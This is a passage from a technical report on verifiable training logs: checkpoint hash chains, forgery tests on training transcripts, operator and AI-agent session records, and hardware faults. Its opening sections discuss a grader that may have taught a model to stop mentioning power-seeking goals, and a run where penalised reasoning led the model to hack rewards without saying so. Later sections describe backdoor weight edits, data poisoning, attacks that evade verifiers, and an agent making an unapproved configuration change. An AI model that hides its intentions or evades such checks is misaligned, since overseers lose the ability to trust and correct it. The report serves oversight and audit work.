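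Redwood Research considered this moderately strong evidence, enough to remove about 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused. It still worries about rare events. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scored, and the grader penalized it only in those. The penalty would then affect 0.1% of 1.5% of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Over a long run, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its average score stayed the same. Redwood estimates the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3%. It couldn't set a firm limit on the effect, partly because OpenAI keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning secret.

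OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research accepts this for those properties, but notes that others, such as rare mentions of bad intentions, might change at a different speed.

Full episode records would allow a more sensitive test. An investigator could search the stored outputs for reasoning that mentions such goals, run the grader on those episodes with and without the reasoning, and compare the scores. An effect too small to see in an average over a million episodes could be obvious in the thousand where it occurs. A clear difference would show that the grader had penalised the model for mentioning those goals, but not that the model had learned from the penalty.

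The Google run comes closest to proving that, because it can be compared with a similar run without access to the reasoning. In the passage that Cheng quotes, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while hacking-related words became 61% less frequent. Anyone who counted only the words would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In the comparison run, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate throughout.

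That is good evidence that a direct penalty on reasoning can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning, at least in a small run. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a grader that was not instructed to look at the reasoning and mostly ignored it. To find out how such a grader affected a particular production model, a developer would have to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the fault, with corrected environments.

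## What do checkpoint hashes prove, and which checkpoints must be kept?

To find out how a faulty grader changed a model, a developer needs a checkpoint from before the fault. Developers routinely save checkpoints to recover from crashes, but they have a strong reason to delete old ones because the files are so large. A log can easily hold the hash of every checkpoint. What the hashes prove depends on how the log links them and on which checkpoint files still exist.

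### Linking checkpoints

A hash on its own identifies a checkpoint but doesn't show where it came from. The log can show this if each checkpoint entry also covers the training that led to it:

e = H(s + p + d + c)

Here e is the hash of the new entry, s is the hash of the saved state, and p is the hash of the parent entry, which describes the checkpoint from which this stretch of training started. The hash d covers the batches read since that checkpoint, and c covers the configuration, with any changes. As in any hash chain, altering one of these items breaks every later link on that branch. Akgül and colleagues propose a similar chain with a link for every step, each covering the change to the weights, the learning rate and the batch.

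After a restart, the previous entry in the log may describe the failed attempt, so each entry needs two links, one for order in time and one for descent. The links for descent form a graph, like this one for an invented run:

```
A ---- B ---- C ---- x                launch 1 (loss spikes)
              |
              +---- D ---- E          launch 2 (restart from C)
              |     |      |
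              |     +--+---+
              |        |
              |        M ---- R       average of D and E, then release
              |
              +---- F                 launch 3 (other data, abandoned)
```

M has two parents because the developer made it by averaging the weights of D and E. Its entry lists both parents and their shares in the average. The K2-Horizon team averaged four checkpoints, so a similar entry for its model would have listed four parents. A verifier with D and E can repeat the averaging with little compute and compare hashes. If the developer had secretly used F in place of D, the hashes would differ.

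To trace the released model, the verifier hashes the file, finds R, and follows the parents back to A. F isn't an ancestor of R, but the log still shows that it existed.

Each segment of a run, meaning the training between two checkpoints, must end at the checkpoint where the next one starts, and the last must end at the submitted model. Comparing hashes is enough to check this. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme for checking randomly chosen segments, but acknowledge that, as described, it would let someone commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. *OVIG* builds in the required continuity by using one ordered list of states, so that no segment has a separate endpoint to falsify.

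### Was the model edited before release?

Suppose an employee takes the final checkpoint, changes a few weights to plant a backdoor, and publishes the result. The published file's hash won't match any entry in the log, however small the edit.

Innocent changes also break the match. Developers often release weights at lower precision or in a different file format. The log therefore needs an export entry with the input hash, the conversion program and the output hash. A verifier can then rerun the conversion, which takes far less computation than training, and would notice if the export had included fine-tuning.

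It helps to hash each block of weights separately and combine the hashes into a Merkle root. If the files don't match, the verifier can then see which layers differ.

An edit made before the last entry is harder to catch. If the employee changes the weights and the developer then logs them as an ordinary checkpoint, the released file will match the log. The edit is inside a segment, and a verifier has to re-run that segment to find it.

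### Weights or the full training state?

The released file contains only weights, so the log needs a hash of the weights alone to match it. But the weights don't fully determine how training continues. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that leaving out any other part of the training state, such as the optimizer's averages, can change the rest of the run.

A hash of the weights alone doesn't identify the state of a training run, because the next update can also depend on the optimizer's running average of past gradients. For example, suppose a weight is 1.00 and the new gradient is 0.2. A simple optimizer updates its running average to 0.9 × (old average) + 0.1 × (gradient), then subtracts a tenth of the result from the weight. If the old average was 0, the new weight is 0.998. If it was 0.5, the new weight is 0.953. The hash of the weights before the step is the same in both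 cases.

When the K2-Horizon team discarded the optimizer state after 210,000 steps, the weights did not change at that moment, so a log with only weight hashes would not have shown the event. A hash of the full state would have changed. Each entry should therefore hold a hash of the weights and a hash of the full state.

### What can a hash show without the file?

If the developer has deleted a checkpoint, its hash can only show whether a copy found later matches the file that was hashed. Without a copy, nobody can test the model, retrain from it or check that training produced it. The developer could have hashed a file of random numbers. Xia and colleagues note that a valid hash does not certify that the computation happened, or anything about the history before the checkpoint.

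An identity check is still useful for claims about the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) warns that without a certificate tied to the released checkpoint, a developer could substitute a weaker checkpoint and still pass an evaluation on a known test set. In its scheme, the developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, then proves the evaluation result without revealing the weights. The proof took 131 seconds to generate for a model with 13 billion weights, and it covers the model's performance but not how the developer trained it.

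### Snapshots from the chips

All of these hashes come from the developer's own software. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a more independent source, the chip's firmware (its built-in software). At random moments, the firmware would pause the computation, copy the weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage, and put a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

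Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to explain each hash. The developer would answer with a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in order and the intermediate checkpoints. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. He estimates that, for an owner of 100,000 chips, about 3,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run the size of Google's PaLM within 30 days of its end. PaLM took about twice as much compute as Marin 32B.

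A snapshot will rarely fall on a step that the developer saved, so to match it to the log, a verifier would usually have to re-run training from the previous checkpoint. Finding the weights in memory is also a practical problem for the firmware, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

### Testing a training transcript

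The idea of checking a model against a record of its training is older than Shavit's proposal. In Proof-of-Learning (Jia et al., 2021), a model's owner proves ownership by producing such a record. Shavit posed, but did not solve, a harder problem in which the developer has the true transcript and wants to pass off a false one.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) worked on the data part of this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their main experiments, they trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also tested published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models, with up to 1 billion weights.

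#### A seed that depends on the data

Someone forging a transcript could pick "random" starting weights that are already close to the final model, or arrange the data so that each batch pushes the weights in a convenient direction. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁) + H(d₂) + … + H(dₙ) + r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training documents, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, to allow several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document completely changes both, so a forger can't tailor the documents to the weights that will be trained on them.

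#### The memorisation test

Choi and colleagues found that models briefly memorise what they have just read. They measure this for a document as

M = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on the document)

Suppose the held-out loss is 3.00, and the loss on a document is 2.98 before the model trains on it and 2.90 afterwards. M, the held-out loss minus the document's loss, then rises from 0.02 to 0.10. On average, M peaked at the first checkpoint after the segment containing the document and then slowly declined. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows recent memorization of the data that the transcript lists for it.

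The test takes little compute because it uses only small samples of the data. For each segment, the verifier computes losses on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size. Computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the training compute. This figure excludes any segments that the verifier re-runs.

#### Results on four kinds of forgery

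| Forgery | What Choi and colleagues simulated | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | The transcript switches from one run to another after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jump, and later checkpoints have no memory of data from before the switch |
| Interpolation | Blends of two real checkpoints replace the training between them | The held-out loss can look normal, but the peaks in memorisation are missing |
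| Addition | One segment secretly includes 50% more web text, or 5% more text in the form of code | The memorisation test misses it, but the weights move unusually far, and re-running the segment exposes it |
| Subtraction | The run skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The test distinguishes even small cuts from honest training |

The subtraction test compares how much M rose for the listed documents and for held-out ones. Its threshold is the rise that 10% of held-out documents fall below. If only 3% of the listed documents fall below it, the run skipped at most about 30% of them. Because this is an upper limit, a high value is a reason to re-run the segment, not proof of cheating. The limit was tight for GPT-2 and the larger Pythia models, but not for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights.

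Addition is the hardest of the four to catch, because the verifier can't test whether the model has memorized documents that the verifier doesn't know about. A forger can also combine addition with subtraction, so that the segment contains the right amount of data and the weights move a normal distance.

#### Limits

Choi and colleagues say their method can't detect small additions of data, so it can't yet find copyright violations or planted backdoors. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would be far too few to notice. The method also misses small edits to the weights. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist in advance and so can't determine the seed.

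A chained log exposes any edit made to the weights after the last entry. It also locks in the stored outputs and rewards from reinforcement learning soon after they are produced, and a verifier can use these to repeat the updates without running the environments again. But the verifier won't detect a small undeclared addition during pre-training without re-running the segment where it occurred.

### Later attacks and repairs

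Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that nobody had fixed the weakness that let researchers forge records that still passed when a verifier re-ran them. They also broke a scheme that checks only statistics of the checkpoints. Their fix works backwards from the checkpoints to artificial data that would have produced them, then tests whether models trained on that data perform well. It picks the best of several rival claims to a model, so it would need changes before it could be used to assess a single developer's log.

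*OVIG* tested an attacker who knows the verification rule and alters the gradients as much as the rule allows. This attack can change chosen predictions while leaving benchmark scores almost the same. It evaded Choi and colleagues' method, Proof-of-Learning and a third scheme, each in at least one setting. *OVIG*'s own check, which compares gradients at the end of a re-run segment, stopped every attack in the tests. The tests involved adapting existing models, and the largest language model had 4 billion weights. They excluded attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state.

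Liu and Sharma confirmed that Choi and colleagues' test can't reliably detect added data. Liu and Sharma's own system replayed a random 1% of updates and almost always caught additions large enough to poison a model.

Checks can also take place during training. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor trains a copy of the model and compares it with the developer's at the same steps, to detect an attack as early as possible. The auditor has to do a lot of training, but a developer who expects a check soon has little time to construct a forgery. A log allows checks like this only if checkpoint entries reach the verifier promptly.

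### What does a verifier need to re-run one segment?

The methods that catch additions and subtle edits all involve repeating some training. For one segment, the verifier needs:

- the full training state at the start and the weights at the end
- every batch in between, in order
- the resolved configuration, the code and the container
- the log entries that fix all of these
- chips and software that reproduce the original arithmetic, exactly or closely.

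If the reproduction is exact, the verifier only has to compare hashes. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, although they trained only small add-ons, not all the weights.

Otherwise, the verifier needs a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues divide the distance between the re-run result and the logged result by the distance the weights moved during the re-run. Honest training gives a value near 0. A forger who skips the training and logs the same weights at both ends of a segment gets 1. A loose tolerance allows cheating. In one test, the trainer stopped 35 steps into a 50-step segment, and the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the limit of 0.65.

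### Which random seeds must be fixed in advance?

The log should fix the seeds for the starting weights and the data order before the first step. With the seed and the generating program, a verifier could recreate the random starting weights of a model such as Microsoft AI's and compare their hash with the first checkpoint entry. Shavit recommends a short seed and a public generator partly because, without them, a developer could present one long run as several short ones, each "starting" where the last had ended.

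If the developer computes the seed from the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, the developer must also fix the number r in the log in advance. Runs that add data later need a new seed for each addition. Marin's Python dataset, for example, would have needed one at around step 174,000. Choi and colleagues allow for this, provided each new dataset is large enough that a forger can't try every possible order.

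Other random choices, such as which parts of a network to switch off during a step, can be derived from a logged seed or from the random-number state in each checkpoint. But the seed that selects segments for checking must come from a source outside the developer, after the developer has committed to the checkpoints, as with grader inputs.

### How far apart should checkpoints be?

The memorisation test doesn't need frequent checkpoints. Choi and colleagues need at least two in each pass through the data, and their subtraction test still worked on the largest Pythia model with 5,000 steps between checkpoints. Re-running segments is more demanding, because the verifier has to start from a saved state. For a run of 192,000 steps, like Marin's, the trade-off looks like this:

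| Steps between checkpoints | Segments | Compute to re-run ten segments, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 768 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 192 | 5.2% |
| 4,000 | 48 | 21% |
| 16,000 | 12 | 83% |

If a developer fabricated a tenth of the segments, ten random checks would catch it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 29 checks at least 95%. With closer checkpoints, each check takes less compute. Closer spacing doesn't help against tampering confined to a single step, because the chance of catching that equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats, so repeating 5.2% of the run gives a 5.2% chance.

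Longer segments can also force a verifier to accept larger errors, because small arithmetic differences build up. However, *OVIG* found that lengthening segments from 1 step to 2,000 cut the stored evidence by a factor of 1,996, and its check still stopped every attack tested. This suggests that wide spacing can work, at least for fine-tuning.

### Which checkpoints should a developer keep?

The log should hold a hash of every checkpoint that the developer saves, even if the developer deletes the file soon afterward. The files worth keeping longest are the starting state, the final state, every checkpoint from which a substantial branch began, and all the parents of a merged model. Without these files, a verifier can't check how the segments of training in the graph connect.

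The next priority is the last checkpoint before each change to the settings, data, code or graders, because faults often begin with a change. For example, if Marin's clipping lapse began at a restart, anyone measuring its effect would want to start from the checkpoint at that restart. Some faults start without a logged change, so the developer should also keep checkpoints at regular, fairly wide intervals. If a verifier later needs finer detail, the developer can re-run one interval and save more checkpoints, as Choi and colleagues suggest. The verifier can then check a short part of that interval.

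Choosing segments at random protects against a developer who keeps only the flattering ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the trainer commits to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data, a public random draw selects some segments, and the trainer deletes the rest. This cut peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests, but the models had at most 500,000 weights, and the researchers simulated the draws without building the public ledger.

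If the draw happens in stages, a trainer who knows there will be ten draws and has already seen ten can fake the rest of the run without being caught by a later draw. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer can't predict later draws from earlier ones. A large pre-training run may pass through its data only once, so its developer would have to hold a draw every few thousand steps to save much storage.

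## Must the log record what operators and AI agents did?

Re-running a segment can show that training alone didn't produce a checkpoint, but not who interfered. The shard entries in the first section also couldn't show who had dropped shard D. To support the authorisation claim, the log needs records about operators, meaning the people, programs and AI agents that can change a run.

Spoczynski and colleagues require that Atlas, the Intel system, let verifiers detect unauthorised operators, and they assume that a company hosting the training may have malicious insiders. They suggest building on in-toto, a framework in which the owner of a software project lists who may carry out each step, so that users can check that no one else did. This suits steps that the owner knows in advance, but Marin's team would have had to extend the list every time it improvised.

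### Three levels of record

The least detailed record is an access record, which lists who could log in to which machines, with what rights and during what period, as well as each actual login. A verifier can use it to rule people out, but if twelve people could write to the checkpoint store on the night of a change, all twelve remain candidates, along with anyone who had stolen one of their passwords.

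The next level adds the commands that changed the run and the approvals for them. An approval is useful only if it specifies exactly what the reviewer agreed to. If a reviewer signs a note reading "OK to lower the gradient limit", an engineer can lower it to 0.02 instead of the intended 0.2 and still produce an approval. The reviewer should therefore sign the hash of the new configuration before it takes effect. The log must also record the rule for who may approve what, since a developer can change that rule during a run.

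A full session recording contains everything the operator typed and the screen displayed. Suppose an engineer had approval to restart from step 80,000 but restarted from step 79,000. The recording might show that the approved checkpoint failed to load and the engineer picked the nearest one that worked. But if the engineer runs `bash fix.sh`, the recording shows only that command and whatever the script prints. A verifier would also need a copy of the script to find out what it did.

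| Level | What it adds to the authorisation claim | Histories it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who could have made the change | One person with access made it, or another did |
| Commands and approvals | Whose account made it, and who had agreed | The engineer typed the command, or an intruder used the engineer's account |
| Full recordings | How it came about, including failed attempts | The engineer made an honest mistake, or staged one |

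### Matching changes to sessions

A developer can falsify any of these records by leaving something out. They become much more valuable when a verifier can compare them with records from a different source. The training program writes the entries about configuration, data and checkpoints, while a login server, which controls access to the cluster, writes the entries about sessions. The comparison runs in both directions:

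1. Every change in configuration, data or a checkpoint should match a session by an operator who had permission to make it, and an approval where the rules require one.
2. Every privileged session, meaning one with the right to alter the run, should match the changes that the operator made, or an entry stating that there were none.

A change that matches no logged session could be the work of an intruder, or the cluster could have an access path that nobody is logging. It is easier to forget to check the sessions that report no changes. If an engineer had write access for 40 minutes and reported no changes, hashes of the configuration and files from before and after the session can confirm that nothing changed.

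It is better to match session entries to launch entries by hash. The session entry holds the hash of the file that an engineer saved, and the launch entry should hold the same one. Matching by time alone doesn't work, because the engineer may edit a file at 14:00 that doesn't take effect until the run restarts at 03:00.

The log must identify programs as well as people. When K2-Horizon's recovery program returned the run to an earlier checkpoint, there was often no human session to match to the rollback. In such cases, the approval is the one engineers gave to the rollback rule, and the verifier can check whether the recorded losses met the rule's conditions.

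The comparison fails if one administrator can edit both sets of records, because that person can delete a change and its session together. A different team should hold the signing key for each set, and each team should send its latest hash outside the company. Members of the two teams could still collude, but only before those hashes went out.

### A checkpoint change with no session

In this invented example, a run stops overnight because of a hardware fault and restarts automatically:

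```
02:10  checkpoint saved    step 40,000, sha256:7c1e...40
02:31  session opened      engineer-07, read-only
02:44  session closed      engineer-07, no changes
03:05  launch 22 stops     hardware fault
03:20  launch 23 starts    loads step 40,000, sha256:e95a...b3
```

The file for step 40,000 changed between 02:10 and 03:20. The only session in that period was engineer-07's, and engineer-07 did not have write access to the checkpoint store. If the log had contained an approved session for converting the file to a new format, the verifier could have repeated the conversion and continued. Without one, the storage may have corrupted the file, someone may have reached it without going through the login server, or a session entry may be missing.

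The developer can narrow down the cause. Comparing the file with a backup shows which weights differ. A failing disk would probably leave nonsense values in places unrelated to the model's structure. Plausible new values confined to one layer would be far more worrying. A gap in the session entry numbers would suggest that an entry was deleted. The storage system may also keep its own list of who wrote to the file. If there is no backup, engineers can re-run training from the previous checkpoint and see whether it reproduces the first hash.

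This may never identify a culprit, but the developer can repair the run without one. If the developer restores the original file and continues from it, the altered file has no effect on the released model. If training continues from the altered file, the developer can't support the authorisation claim for any later checkpoint on that branch. The training program should therefore compare the two hashes before it starts. Stopping at 03:20 delays the run by a few minutes, whereas a developer who finds the mismatch six weeks later could lose six weeks of training.

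### The ByteDance case

The ByteDance dismissal mentioned in the first section depended on records like these. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. It said that the episode had not affected its commercial projects or large language models, and that social-media posts about a cluster of 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars were overblown. The company then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

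This October the former intern said on a podcast that he had interfered with another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days, using a program that GPT had written for him to stop or stall them. The Chinese news site Phoenix covered the dispute in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A court had ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's claims for 8 million yuan and a public apology. ByteDance has appealed. The extent of the interference is still disputed. Former colleagues, three of them under their own names, allege that it affected two projects over four months.

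The colleagues say they found the cause by accident. On 30 July 2024 they noticed altered code on one machine, in the data-loading part of PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. They then checked the login records and found that only the machine's owner and the intern had logged in. They were doing the previous section's cross-check by hand, after months of being unable to tell whether the hardware, the data, the settings or the code was at fault. If the training program had hashed its library files at every launch, the hashes would have revealed an unlogged change the first time it launched with altered code.

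*被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), from another Chinese technology outlet, 快科技, relays further allegations and stresses that they come from one side only. According to the colleagues, someone had altered a shared file of weights, and one project recovered only after a researcher downloaded a fresh copy. They also say that the scripts restored the files' old modification times to make the failures look random. Anyone with the right access can reset a modification time, which is a good reason to log hashes instead, whether or not the allegations are true.

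Two people had used that machine, and login records don't show what either of them did there. In 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), ByteDance insiders say the intern at first denied the interference and blamed another intern. With signed records of commands, stored away from the machine, investigators could have checked that denial. The records could also have helped them determine whether there were only five incidents or whether the interference went on for four months.

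The case also shows why access and approval need separate records. The intern said he acted because a newer intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) reports that when the podcast's host asked whether the two had done the same thing, he said no, because the other intern had administrator rights and was more open about it. An entry reading "job stopped" would look the same in both cases. An access record would show which of them had the right to stop jobs, but that right does not include permission to stop a particular colleague's job for no good reason. Only an approval record could show whether anyone had agreed to stopping that job.

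The colleagues also allege that the intern took part in the team's debugging meetings while the failures continued. One of the people investigating a fault may have caused it, so someone outside the team should hold the session records.

### AI agents as operators

AI agents now write much of the code at leading laboratories, and in the Amazon tool described earlier, an agent chooses settings for training jobs. An agent that can change a run is an operator and should have its own identity in the log. If it works through an engineer's account, its changes will appear under the engineer's name. A verifier also needs to know which model acted, who instructed it, what permissions it had, and whether the developer kept the transcript.

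*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for recording AI agents' sessions. The February draft, posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, is a work in progress. Each record identifies the model and its provider, and lists the session's messages, tool calls and results in order, along with any available reasoning and events such as a change in permissions. It can also include the version of the code that the agent was working on. A separate field identifies the tool that made the recording. The agent should not have access to that tool, since it could use it to remove evidence from its own transcript.

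The draft covers the model and the transcript better than it covers instructions and permissions. A message marked "user" can come from a human or from another agent, and the contributor field distinguishes humans from AI without identifying the person. The format can record changes in permissions but doesn't require a list of the agent's initial permissions. Developers could fill both gaps by adding their own fields, which the format allows. If the agent runs on an unreleased model, they should also add a hash of the weights, because a name doesn't reliably identify a model that changes every week.

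An entry for a change by an agent could look like this (all values invented):

```
actor            agent-118
model            sha256:40be...6a
acting for       engineer-04
instruction      "Find out why data loading is slow and fix it"
permissions      edit loader settings, restart launches
change           shuffle: feistel -> linear
approval         none
transcript       sha256:d27c...15
```

The agent was allowed to edit loader settings, and the new shuffle may well be faster. But Marin switched away from a linear shuffle because it seemed to be harming the run, and engineer-04 probably didn't have this change in mind. The instruction and the empty approval field make it doubtful that the change was authorised, though someone who saw only the permissions would think it was. The developer could prevent such cases by requiring human approval for any change that alters the main configuration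 hash.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. If engineer-04 starts one agent, which starts ten more, and one of those overwrites a checkpoint, the verifier has to trace the instructions back through two sessions to reach a person. Each record therefore needs a link to the session that gave the instruction. Birkholz and colleagues hold that responsibility for an agent's actions ultimately lies with people or organisations, but engineer-04 may not even know that the checkpoint exists.

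The case for keeping full transcripts is stronger for agents than for people. An investigator can ask an engineer what happened, but a month later a model may no longer have the session in its context and may make up an explanation. The transcript already exists as text, so keeping it takes little extra effort. Its tool calls are more reliable evidence than its reasoning, which can leave things out, as happened in Google's small run. Some providers also encrypt the reasoning, so a developer who uses another company's agent may be unable to read it.

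Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping agent records for at least 12 months, based on a comparison of existing logging rules. Twelve months is a short period for a provenance log, because legal disputes can last longer. ByteDance and its former intern were still in court more than two years after the events.

### Is it worth recording every session?

Recording everything human operators do has serious drawbacks. If 50 engineers each spend six hours a day logged in during a 100-day run, the recordings will total 30,000 hours, which would take one person about 15 years of full-time work to watch. Software can search the text, but only for what somebody has thought to look for, and most of the hours would show engineers reading charts and error messages.

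Recordings also capture how fast people work, the mistakes they corrected and any private messages that appeared on their screens. Staff could reasonably worry that managers would use this to judge them. Engineers who dislike being recorded may look for unrecorded ways into the cluster, which would undermine the cross-check.

Recorded passwords are a more immediate danger. A program that records keystrokes captures a password even when the screen hides it, and engineers often paste access keys into commands. A thief who obtained the recordings could use those credentials to tamper with the run. Command records have the same problem to a lesser degree, so the recorder should remove known secrets before it stores anything. The log should contain only hashes of the recordings, because nobody can delete text from an append-only log.

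Most claims don't need a full record of what operators and AI agents did. Descent, data, procedure and compute claims depend on what changed in the run, and the authorisation claim also depends on who changed it and who agreed to the change. None of these claims depends on what an engineer looked at between changes. If operators can alter the run only through a small set of logged commands, records of those commands and their approvals are enough.

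That condition fails when someone logs in to a machine with unrestricted rights, as administrators sometimes must for urgent repairs. They can then replace a library file without using any of the logged commands, which is what the ByteDance colleagues say happened. Nobody can list in advance every command that might change the run in such a session, so the log should record these sessions in full. The recorder has to send its output to another machine during the session, because an administrator could switch it off or delete its files. If the recording stops at 02:15 and the session lasts until 02:50, the developer knows which 35 minutes to ask about and can rehash the files on the machine the administrator logged in to before the next launch.

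## Which hardware and system changes matter?

In a large training run, spare machines replace faulty ones every day, often without human involvement. Most swaps don't affect the model, but some hardware changes alter the weights, the training settings or who controls the machines.

### How hardware affects the weights

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits:

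```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101
```

Real chips usually add with more precision. Google's TPUs multiply numbers in a 16-bit format, good for two or three decimal digits, and add the products in a 32-bit format, good for about seven (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). The rounding errors are tiny but still present. Each chip computes gradients for its share of the batch, and the chips then add their results. Spreading the same batch over a different number of chips changes the order of these additions, and therefore the rounding. After one step the weights may differ only in their last digits, but their hashes will be completely different.

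The software beneath the training program can have the same effect. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that to get identical results from repeated runs on one machine, Meta's engineers had to turn off some optimisations in the attention layers, require Nvidia's cuDNN library to use repeatable algorithms, and disable the library's auto-tuner, which picks whichever algorithm runs fastest. With the auto-tuner on, two machines with the same driver could use different algorithms, so the log should record this setting as well as the software versions.

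Every launch entry also needs the layout, which is how the chips divide the work, because a checkpoint doesn't determine it. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026), of Argonne National Laboratory, describes a checkpoint format that lets a run resume with a different layout from the one in use when the checkpoint was saved. The checkpoint's hash would still match, but the arithmetic after it could differ.

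### Marin's two moves

When Marin lost access to some chips and went from four TPU slices to three, its old batch of 8,192 sequences no longer divided evenly among the slices. The team reduced the batch to 7,680 sequences, or 2,560 per slice, so each update for the next 2,510 steps averaged the gradient over 6% fewer sequences.

The run went back to its old batch size when it moved to an older generation of TPU, so a verifier who compared only batch sizes would think the run had returned to its original state. The log therefore needs a hardware entry for each move, linked to the configuration entry for the change in batch size.

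### How often do machines fail?

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's 2024 figures for Llama 3 405B, whose training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a newer Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The rate is lower, but the job is larger, so it would still be interrupted about nine times a day. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, most often through faults in the GPUs' memory.

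Meta estimates that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, while the smaller job's rate would imply one about every 50 minutes. Restarting the whole run after each failure would waste more than half the time, so Meta designed a system that divides the GPUs into groups, each with a full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, its group drops out and the others continue. A test with 98,000 GPUs used 12 groups, so losing one cut the batch by a twelfth.

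In Meta's estimate, each 18-minute cycle has 3 minutes of stalling, 7 minutes with 11 groups and 8 minutes with all 12. Nearly half of the training steps would therefore use a smaller batch. Meta also recommends multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of groups still working, here √(11/12), or about 0.96. In this system, a broken GPU changes the batch size and the learning rate within minutes without anyone editing a file.

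Smaller experiments on 256 GPUs found no lasting effect on model quality. But a verifier who re-runs a segment still needs to know which groups contributed to each step. One bit per group per step would record this, which comes to 300 kilobytes for 12 groups over 200,000 steps. The returning group resumes with the data it had not yet read, so some batches enter training later than scheduled, and the log would also need each group's position in the data.

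### When a chip gives wrong answers

Some faulty chips keep running and return wrong numbers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, said to expect such an event to affect training every week or two. In Meta's newer job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. These figures include only detected cases.

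*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of such faults. Each was paired with a healthy machine, and both trained the same model using a compiler that fixes the order of operations. In pre-training, the loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights on the faulty machines gradually drifted from those on the healthy machines. On one machine the drift began only after step 450.

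The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the faulty machines. On CosmosQA, a reading test, most of the resulting models scored about 90%, like the model from the healthy machine. One scored zero because its loss had spiked near the end of training. Each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, which makes the effects easier to see than in a run with thousands of healthy machines.

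The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it belongs in the log. *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. If a developer finds a machine that is corrupting data, the log should record which steps the machine took part in and what the developer did about it. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, recommend recomputing the latest step when an update looks suspicious, a method that worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. A repeated step should have its own entry, like any other rollback.

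These entries also protect an honest developer, because undetected corruption in the original run could look like tampering when a verifier re-runs the segment on healthy chips. A dishonest developer could also blame a mismatch on a faulty chip. Re-running the segment on the suspect machine may not show which explanation is true, since Ma and colleagues found that one machine made errors far less often when their measurements reduced its workload. A fault report made at the time, with test results for a named machine, is much better evidence than an explanation given after the mismatch.

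### Which changes need their own entry?

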